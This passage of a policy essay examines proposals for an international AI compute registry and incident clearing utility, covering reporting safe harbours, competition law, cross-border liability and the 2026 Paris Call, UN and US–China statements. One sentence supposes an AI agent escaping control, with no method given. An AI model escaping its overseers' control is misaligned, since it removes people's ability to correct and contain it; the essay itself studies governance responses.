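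China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A clearing utility might not count as either, but a cautious company would ask before sharing data, and the answer might not come until after the incident was over. A treaty with China would therefore need to include advance approval for sharing a short list of data fields.

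Pooling all this material would also make the utility a target. The Congressional Research Service raises the same concern about storing details of models and cyber threats in US federal systems. This risk is another reason to begin with a few precise fields, since a thief could then take less.

### Protection for companies that report

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database asks why companies don't share their incidents after eight years of invitations. They have the engineers and records to explain what went wrong. But a plaintiff who sues for damages has to establish harm, and an incident report is a written account of harm. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial (discovery), so the plaintiff's lawyers can request the report, and a better report is more useful to them.

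The fear has grown with recent litigation. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 related lawsuits were pending. OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability claims. Many companies do collect bug reports and user complaints, which contain some of the same information without the words "harm" or "incident".

McGregor advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't add to their liability. This could make each company's products safer, but it would leave a clearing utility with few records to match. The approach is also uncomfortably close to the cyber insurance practice of using lawyers to keep investigators' findings off the record.

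A safe harbour would change the incentive by protecting the report and leaving responsibility for the event where it was. In the made-up case, it could work as follows:

1. The developer notices that its update is corrupting records and files a report within 24 hours.
2. Injured firms can't use the report as evidence in court, and regulators can't base a fine on it alone.
3. The developer must preserve its logs, test results and internal messages, which remain open to discovery in the usual way.
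4. The firms can still sue, using those records and their own.
5. The developer loses the protection if it lied, left out something important or kept supplying the faulty version.

The hardest question in such a design is whether to protect the records that a report leads a plaintiff to. If a report mentions a failed test on 3 May and the plaintiff can then demand the records of that test, the developer may still regret reporting. But if the law also shields those records, a company could keep its worst evidence from plaintiffs by mentioning it in a report. Protecting the report but not the underlying records seems the better choice, because the safe harbour would otherwise deprive victims of evidence. Some companies would still not report voluntarily, and compulsory reporting would have to cover them.

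American aviation has used a limited safe harbour for decades. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally won't punish an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. It matters that NASA has no power to punish anyone. A clearing utility could likewise receive reports while national regulators kept the power to impose penalties.

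In the United States, companies that share cyber threat information under the 2015 act's rules are protected from liability and antitrust claims, and the information is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The act doesn't specifically address AI. Hugging Face's account of the attack on its servers would probably have qualified as cyber threat information, but a report that a faulty update had corrupted invoices probably wouldn't. The act also doesn't protect sharing with foreign governments, which would be a serious gap for an international utility.

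Companies can't be sure the act will still be in force when they need it. It lapsed from 30 September to 12 November 2025. Congress then renewed it until 30 January 2026, let it lapse again for several days, and renewed it until September. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says this history makes it hard for companies to plan. The latest extension ends on 11 December. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State told Security Magazine that short renewals are counterproductive. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035. A company deciding whether to admit a mistake will think about lawsuits several years away, so a safe harbour should at least protect past reports permanently.

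Under the EU's cyber rules for critical sectors, reporting an incident doesn't by itself increase a company's liability. This protection is narrower than the American one because it doesn't stop a report from being used in court.

McGregor recommends that governments begin with AI security incidents, for which reporting systems and political support already exist, and extend reporting to other harms later. A US bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary steps. Beginning with security also makes sense for a clearing utility, though it would at first exclude failures that involve no attacker, such as the faulty update.

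### Competition law

Both bodies would collect information about rival companies. The registry would hold their computing capacity and perhaps their training plans, and a loss-sharing scheme would require rivals to check each other's figures. Such exchanges attract scrutiny under competition law because companies can use them to raise prices or limit supply together.

The US Justice Department recently pursued a case of this kind against Agri Stats, a company that collected data from meat processors. It accused the company of circulating sensitive information that helped the processors raise prices and cut output. The case ended in a settlement. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, cites it as a reason for clearer rules on information sharing.

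Under 1993 guidance for the health industry, which other industries also relied on, US antitrust agencies normally did not challenge an exchange of price and cost data if a third party managed it, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five companies, none contributing more than 25%. The agencies have since withdrawn the guidance, but a compute registry would have struggled to meet its conditions anyway. So few companies train frontier models that a total for the group might reveal each company's share, and three-month-old data would be of little use in an incident. An independent body could still collect the details without showing them to competitors.

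In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They have since opened an inquiry into new ones. In *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, asks the agencies to cover AI safety and security in any new guidelines.

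Unclear rules can discourage cooperation that might be legal. LawAI says that AI laboratories have held back from some joint safety work, including agreements to pause or pace the growth of training runs, because they fear antitrust enforcement.

An agreement to slow down is much riskier under competition law than an exchange of incident reports, because it limits what the companies produce. A warning that version 4.2 of a model corrupts invoices does not restrict production, and each developer can decide for itself how to respond. The utility's legal position would be weaker if it asked all developers to withdraw a whole class of models, so it should leave such requests to governments, which have the authority to make them.

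An article on the legal site Lawfare suggests two ways to reduce the uncertainty. Congress could create a safe harbour modelled on the one for cybersecurity, or the agencies could announce that they will weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against any harm to competition. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Antitrust* pages have considered the narrower question of whether existing antitrust law already allows safety cooperation among competitors or the agencies need to give clearer guidance. Several experts in the Chamber's *The Prompt* also want the new collaboration guidelines to restore safe harbours.

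Guidance is less open to abuse than a broad exemption, which could protect a cartel that called itself a safety programme. But guidance only describes what the agencies intend to do. Private plaintiffs could still sue, and a court could disagree with the guidance.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with the President's approval. Anyone who acts under such an agreement has a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims, including those brought by private plaintiffs. LawAI suggests that AI companies could use section 708 to share information about dangerous capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists the section among the few that don't expire with the rest of the act. After 11 December, the government could therefore lose its power to demand information under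 section 705 but still be able to approve agreements for companies to share it voluntarily.

Section 708 wouldn't protect the same companies in Europe. EU competition law allows an agreement between rivals if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets these conditions. Companies setting up a utility with members in the US and Europe would want guidance from both competition authorities before it started.

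### Claims across borders

Loss clearing, unlike information clearing, would require establishing who is liable, where victims can claim, whether other countries will enforce the result, and who supervises the money.

Present liability law would leave much of the loss in the made-up case uncovered. American courts are generally reluctant to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, and the injured firms may be entitled to little under their contracts. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. But only individuals can claim under it, and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, so a delivery company couldn't use it to claim for corrupted customer records.

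Legislators could change this. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a LawAI report, recommends that the United States adopt strict liability for some AI harms and require insurance for certain uses. For an international fund, states would also need to agree on which losses count, including financial ones. Otherwise, victims of the same failure could receive full compensation in one country and none in another.

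Firms in ten countries might also sue in ten courts, and those courts could disagree about whether the developer was at fault. The nuclear treaties usually avoid this by sending claims to the country where the accident happened, but when a model runs in one country and fails in ten others, it isn't obvious where the accident happened. States could choose the developer's home country, which is simple but would force small foreign firms to sue far from home. They could also create a claims commission.

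After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a UN commission dealt with about 2.7 million claims and paid fixed sums for many of the smaller ones. It could work at that scale because the Security Council had already declared Iraq liable and set aside part of its oil revenue. An AI claims commission would need its founding treaty to provide both a rule on liability and a source of money.

A victim who wins may still have to collect from a developer whose assets are abroad. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 requires its members to enforce many of each other's civil judgments. The EU has joined, but the United States has signed without ratifying. Private arbitrators' awards are much easier to enforce abroad. More than 170 states, including the United States, China and every EU member, belong to the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign awards with limited exceptions.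 Developers and their business customers could therefore agree in their contracts to send claims to one panel of arbitrators. People who had signed no such contract would still need a court or a commission.

The fund would need a supervisor to check that it has the money it promises. Sweden's regulator could fine Nasdaq Clearing after the 2018 default only because Swedish and EU law put the clearing house under its supervision. A fund that takes contributions and pays for members' losses would probably count as an insurer and need a licence. In the United States, a federal law of 1986 lets companies with similar risks form their own liability insurer, get a licence in one state and operate in every state. American developers could use this law now to set up a mutual. Foreign members and claims would bring in other countries' insurance laws, and no international supervisor exists to replace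 the national ones.

### What could start under present law

The US government has already ordered something like a national contact point for information clearing. The 2026 executive order told the Treasury and security agencies to form, by 2 July, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that would collect information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules*, a law firm's analysis, places it alongside an earlier plan for a voluntary AI information-sharing centre. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. Because the clearinghouse deals with cybersecurity, it would not help with the faulty update.

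In the table, "in part" means that a function could begin with volunteers or in some countries, but would have large gaps.

| Body | Function | Legal conditions it needs | Could it start under present law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | A common format for chip identifiers | A simple mandate; a private association would do | Yes |
| Registry | Records of chip sales and owners | Mandate, power to compel, permission to share, competition safeguards | In part, through volunteers, export licences and federal contracts |
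| Registry | Records of cloud customers and uses | Mandate, power to compel, permission to share, competition safeguards | In part, where providers and their customers agree |
| Registry | Inspections by an international body | Treaty or host-country consent, legal right of entry, protection of secrets | In part, where owners and governments consent |
| Clearing utility | Receiving voluntary reports | A simple mandate, safe harbour | Yes, most easily for security incidents |
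| Clearing utility | Receiving compulsory reports from several countries | Mandate, power to compel, permission to share | No |
| Clearing utility | Matching reports and sending warnings | Permission to share, competition guidance | In part, using information without secrets or personal data |
| Clearing utility | Sharing losses among members | Contracts, arbitration, competition safeguards, supervision | Yes, through a licensed mutual in one country |
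| Clearing utility | Compensating non-members across borders | Treaty, agreed liability, jurisdiction, enforcement, supervision | No |

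## Why the proposals are directions of travel and not commitments

A few parts of the registry and the clearing utility could start under current law, but no government has committed to starting them. Some official statements from autumn 2026 could be mistaken for commitments, so it helps to have a way to distinguish them from aims.

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues provided one in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), a paper on international institutions. They rate an arrangement on three scales:

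- Obligation: are the parties legally bound, so that ignoring the rule is a breach of law?
- Precision: how exactly does the rule state what they must do?
- Delegation: does a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, have authority to interpret the rule, apply it or settle disputes?

An arrangement can be legally binding without being precise, or the reverse. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was legally binding but required little beyond research and cooperation. The Montreal Protocol, two years later, named the chemicals and set dates for cutting them. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was fairly precise, but the governments that signed it made clear that it wasn't legally binding.

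A commitment needs a fair amount of both precision, so that people can tell whether a party has broken it, and obligation, so that a breach has consequences. Some commitments need almost no delegation. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, agreed on binding missile limits and checked each other's compliance with their own satellites. A registry or a clearing utility would need some delegation, because it would be a third party and the states that agreed to create it would have to give it some authority.

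### The UN call

On 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wanted independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day, he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

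A UN Secretary-General can't bind member states, so Guterres's call creates no obligation. It sets a deadline, but states could meet it with a framework that contains neither a registry nor a clearing utility. He also didn't name an overseer.

The summit's statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments and investors to put more money into AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give countries a basic level of computing power. The pools are meant to widen access, but each operator would also need to keep a list of its chips and users. If several regions kept these lists in the same format, the lists would together form a small compute registry that no major power had to approve.

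### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI safety and security, of 9 November 2026, has more signers and more detail. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, with the list open to additions. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face.

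The United States, China, Google, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia and TSMC did not sign. Of the five companies that Epoch AI says hold 71% of the world's AI compute, only Microsoft signed. A registry limited to the signers' holdings would therefore leave out most of the world's AI chips. The signers are better suited to incident reporting, since they include OpenAI and Hugging Face, the two companies at the centre of the July breach.

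The signers use firm language for some points and soft language for others. Developers commit to having a way to shut down models under their control, governments commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels, and the signers agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. On incidents, they only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify events and sharing timely information, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". That mechanism could grow into information clearing, but governments could also explore it and decide it wouldn't help without breaking a commitment.

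The governments recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. This is the closest any of the autumn statements comes to loss clearing, but it concerns liability and doesn't mention a fund. None of the signers mentions a record of chips. The text itself also varies, with the Canadian version listing transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent areas of consensus, while the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

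*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA says the call lacks teeth. The criticism is fair in terms of obligation and delegation, because the call has no deadlines and nobody has authority to decide whether a signer has complied.

### The United States and China

After a September summit in Washington, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese foreign ministry calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

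Of everything either government has accepted, the channel is closest to a working part of a clearing utility. But Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what had to be reported or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If China had said nothing about an escaped agent in October, the United States could not have pointed to a rule that China had broken.

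Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI rules at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that the two leaders agreed that day to establish minimum guardrails but did not go into a definition of superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should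 involve humans* (2026)). That agreement could be important, but it would not create a record of chips or incidents.

In the United States, Trump brought together top executives in September, and they signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

| Statement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Nearest point to either body |
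|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres's call | None | Low, apart from the one-year deadline | An independent overseer, unnamed | Openness about incidents and near misses |
| Paris Call | Political | Mixed, with no deadlines | None | Exploring a mechanism for sharing incidents |
| US–China incident channel | Political | Low: no public threshold, staff or follow-up | None | Direct warnings between two governments |
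| Shenzhen statements | Political at most | Very low | None | None |

### Reasons to hold back

Governments that like either body could give four reasons for not committing to it yet: the checks aren't ready, the legal powers are missing, the most important states are absent, and the design might rely on a measure that becomes outdated. These reasons don't apply equally to the registry, information clearing and loss clearing.

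| Reason | Registry | Information clearing | Loss clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks not ready | Weak for holdings, strong for uses | Weak | Strong |
| Missing legal powers | Strong for compulsory entries | Strong for compulsory reports | Strong across borders, weak within one country |
| Absent states | Strong | Depends on the number of members | Strong |
| Measure may age | Weak for holdings, strong for thresholds | Weak | Moderate |

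Most of the tools for confirming who owns which chips already work or need only engineering, so unfinished hardware is a poor reason to put off an ownership register. A treaty that depends on knowing what every chip computes would need that hardware, so governments have good reason not to promise one. Information clearing needs no new hardware, because staff can send out a report marked as unconfirmed. Loss clearing needs confirmed figures. In the earlier example, one company that reported half its compute shifted $5 billion of costs to its competitors, and few governments would sign up to a formula that was so easy to cheat.

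A government that lacks the necessary legal powers may be unable to act immediately, but it can still promise to acquire them. States often make such promises before they legislate. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 and passed the law that lets inspectors into American factories about eighteen months later. A government that cites the lack of a statute should at least be able to point to a bill that would grant the powers it needs.

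The registry would suffer most from the absence of major states. Nvidia is American, so without the United States an international body would have no right to the company's sales records, which cover most of the market. Loss clearing has a similar weakness, because a fund without the leading developers' home countries would have few contributors for the many victims it would need to compensate.

Information clearing can begin with fewer members, though perhaps not with nine. To match reports across borders, the utility needs reports from at least two countries. Suppose an incident hits ten of the UN's 193 members at random. The chance that at least two of the nine Paris signers are among them is about 7%. If the utility had fifty members, the chance would be 78%. Real incidents would hit heavy users of AI such as Britain and Japan more often, so the true figure for the Paris group is probably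 a good deal higher. Still, a group of nine would miss many incidents unless companies in other countries could report to it directly.

Compute thresholds can become outdated, but a list of owners doesn't carry that risk, and a clearing utility doesn't need a compute threshold. It does need categories of incident, which can also become outdated quickly. The categories in California's law failed to cover the July breach when the law was less than a year old.

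A treaty can be designed so that much of its detail is easy to update. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority of members, with support from both richer and poorer countries, can tighten the cuts for chemicals already on the list. The change then binds every member without a new round of ratification. A registry treaty could put its reporting threshold in an annex that members can amend in the same way, and a loss-sharing fund could revise its formula every year. The risk that numbers will go out of date is therefore a much stronger reason to keep them out of the main text than to avoid having a treaty.

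The case for stating only a direction is strong for cross-border loss clearing and for any registry of uses. It is rather weak for a common chip format and a voluntary exchange of incident reports, where the main obstacle is that governments haven't decided to do it.

### The case for a binding treaty now

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published the draft agreement that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI wants the United States and China to lead a coalition that would track chips and check how they are used, to make up for the two countries' lack of trust in each other.

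The best argument for acting now is that waiting makes several of the obstacles worse. If the computing power sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a two-year delay will leave about six times as much compute to track in each quarter's sales. The chips sold in the meantime will have changed hands without any record. Better algorithms will also make small hidden clusters more useful, and the few companies that make advanced chips may have more competitors. If AI threatens human survival, even a well-designed treaty would be useless if it came too late. A commitment could also lead governments to fund the missing verification technology and pass the missing inspection laws, which they rarely do for a treaty that nobody has promised to join.

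This is a good argument for starting to count chips, but it doesn't solve the problem of who would sign. MIRI itself says its agreement would be technically sufficient today but that the political will for it doesn't exist. Without the two countries that train most frontier models, the ban would mainly bind states that have no such training to stop. MIRI hopes the draft will guide research and policy, so even this very strict proposal is, for now, a direction of travel.

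Scholefield, Martin and Barten try to avoid this problem in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) by recommending a conditional AI safety treaty. Governments would sign now, and an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee training above a compute threshold. Members would have to pause development only if the institutes found unacceptable risks, such as a loss of control. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated would risk little by signing, because it would not expect the pause to happen.

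The proposal is weakest at the moment of the trigger, because one country may by then be well ahead and would have the most to lose from agreeing that the condition had been met. The institutes would also need access to the models, which is difficult for China in particular. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

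A conditional commitment might suit the clearing utility better. Members could agree, for example, that if authorities in three countries confirm the same fault, every member must search its own files and answer within 24 hours. The trigger would be existing reports rather than a prediction about a model, and complying would take a few days of staff time. But someone would have to notice that the three faults were the same, so members would need a small version of the utility before the condition could be met.

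### The case against international or compute-based regimes

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, has been a careful critic of compute-based rules. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI rules should apply to the large companies that develop the models, perhaps based on their research spending, rather than to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. They point out that newer models gain much of their ability from computing done after the main training run. Many risks also come from how a company works, including how it protects its models and uses them internally, which a FLOP count doesn't measure. Ball has also criticised public calls to ban superintelligence as too vague to turn into policy.

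Kratsios objects to international control as such, and he has a serious argument behind him. Other countries can see a national regulator's mistake and avoid copying it, but a global regulator's mistake affects everyone. An institution that controlled access to the world's compute would also be hard to remove if it behaved badly. Nobody yet knows what good AI regulation looks like, so this may be an unusually bad time to settle on one version.

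These arguments are strong against permits and caps but weaker against a registry. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach needs a way to identify the largest developers, and records of who rents the most compute would help. Countries could still try different rules while using a shared incident form, which would, if anything, make those experiments easier to compare.

Critics can fairly object that the registry may become more than a list, since Behrens and colleagues and Belfield all treat registration as a first step towards controlling access to compute. Supporters who want the registry only to collect information would be more convincing if its founding document barred it from issuing permits and required a new treaty to give it that power.

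### The case for waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues don't think better drafting would solve the problem. The United States has no reason to constrain its AI companies through an international agreement when it can regulate them at home. Middle powers fear losing access to the technology, and companies hold most of the relevant information. In these conditions, they argue, rapid progress may be possible only once the consequences of doing nothing become too serious to ignore.

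Governments strengthened international cooperation on nuclear safety and financial regulation only after something failed, although experts had understood the dangers for years. Countries adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. The 2007–08 financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, and to the Basel III rules for banks.

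The 2026 breach is a partial test of the theory, since it happened four months after the paper came out. Nearly five months later, governments had produced the Paris Call, a UN deadline and an incident channel with no public threshold, but no convention. That fits the theory fairly well, because nobody died and Hugging Face stopped the attack within days. It may also mean that only a very bad crisis would produce a convention, and most people would want to avoid a policy that depends on such a crisis.

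Wilkinson and colleagues propose preparing for a crisis rather than simply waiting for one. They warn that crises often produce governance, but not reliably good governance, and that the response works best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. They recommend writing treaty frameworks in advance, in modules that governments could adopt quickly, and giving national AI safety institutes formal crisis powers, with conditions that trigger them. They also want shutdown procedures, informal contacts between experts and better channels between companies and governments.

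Clearing in finance developed in much this way. When the bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the London clearing house LCH was guaranteeing its interest-rate swaps, whose payments were calculated on a total of about $9 trillion. LCH closed them out using only the margin Lehman had deposited, and no other member lost money. A year later, the G20 leaders agreed that all standardised contracts of this type should go through clearing houses by the end of 2012. They could agree so quickly because clearing houses already existed and had just worked. If a systemic AI incident happened in 2027, governments would have no comparable institution to extend.

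### Whether "direction of travel" is an excuse

Calling the proposals "directions of travel" is convenient for a government that wants credit for caring about a problem but doesn't want to commit to solving it. It can welcome every proposal, attend every summit and say each year that the technology isn't ready, without breaking any promise.

A government can also have good reason to call a proposal a "direction of travel". If it doesn't know whether a registry should list chips, customers or both, it would be wrong to fix the answer in a treaty, but it could still pay for a trial of each. A direction of travel should guide what a government does now, so it is fair to ask which steps it has taken this year that it would not have taken otherwise, who is responsible for them and when they will be finished. The critics are right about any government that has taken no such steps.

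Countries can do a good deal to carry out a commitment before it takes full effect, as they have with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It opened for signature in September 1996 but can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of them haven't, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The signatories still set up a preparatory commission in Vienna within two months of the treaty's opening. It has built more than 300 of a planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, which listen for explosions in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. Its data also help countries issue tsunami warnings, which gives governments a reason to keep paying for it even if they doubt the treaty will ever come into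 force.

This is encouraging for information clearing. A small office could collect and match reports while governments argued about whether to make reporting compulsory, and companies might find the office useful for ordinary software faults as well as disasters. Early agreement on chip identifiers could help the registry in the same way, since owners could use them to trace stolen hardware.

The comparison is limited, though, because the test ban's signatories had agreed on a full text in 1996, so the commission knew exactly what network to build and had a mandate and a budget to build it. The proposed AI bodies have no agreed text, design, mandate or budget.

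A test ban is also easier to monitor, because an underground explosion sends waves through the earth whether or not the government responsible reports it. An AI incident may leave traces only on the servers of the developer and the victim, so the network would depend much more on people choosing to report. The comparison offers almost no support for loss clearing, because a monitoring station can collect data provisionally but a fund can't provisionally compensate a bankrupt firm.

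Members of the test ban treaty have sensors in place, but after thirty years they still can't demand an on-site inspection because the treaty hasn't entered into force. A registry that started with voluntary entries could get stuck in the same way, with good records of honest owners but no right to inspect anyone else.

### How an aim would become an obligation

Six steps would show that governments were moving from a direction towards a commitment. Outsiders could observe each of them.

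| Step | What an outsider would see | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Several governments put the same incident definition or chip identifier into their rules | The OECD has a candidate form for incidents; the Paris signers see value in aligning classification |
| A pilot | Named offices exchange real reports and publish the results | Singapore has proposed one |
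| A budget | Money for staff over several years | None announced for either body |
| A mandate | A decision that names the body and its tasks | None |
| Ratification | Enough legislatures approve a binding text for it to take effect | No text open for signature |
| A sanction for breach | A written penalty, and someone who applies it | None |

The order can vary. The test ban commission had a mandate and a budget long before most countries ratified the treaty, and a pilot could help governments choose their definitions. But a shared definition has to come fairly early, because a duty to report "serious incidents" has no force if each country decides for itself what is serious.

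The US–China channel could move up this list quickly. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports Bessent's view, before the Shenzhen meeting, that the two countries must cooperate on AI risks while they compete, and says the dialogue would include sharing testing methods. If the governments published a reporting threshold and the names of two offices, the channel would become far more precise without a treaty. A monthly test message would show whether it worked. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly calls for Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking.

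The steps that follow a political promise take longer than leaders expect. The G20's promise on clearing was precise and had a deadline of the end of 2012, but it was not law. The United States passed a law to carry it out in 2010, and the EU did so in 2012. American firms first had to clear certain swaps in March 2013, and the first EU firms in June 2016, three and a half years after the deadline. If governments took as long over AI incidents, a promise made at the end of Guterres's year, in November 2027, would bind the first companies in 2031 on the American schedule and in 2034 on the European one.

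Each body would need a different sanction. A registry could make access to new chips depend on honest entries, and losing that access would be a heavy penalty while a few companies make nearly all the chips. A clearing utility could stop sending warnings to a state that hid incidents, but that would leave the state's hospitals and banks exposed to faults they hadn't caused. It would do better to publish a finding against the government and let national regulators fine the company involved. Loss clearing has the simplest remedy, since a member that refused to contribute could lose its cover and the money it had already deposited.
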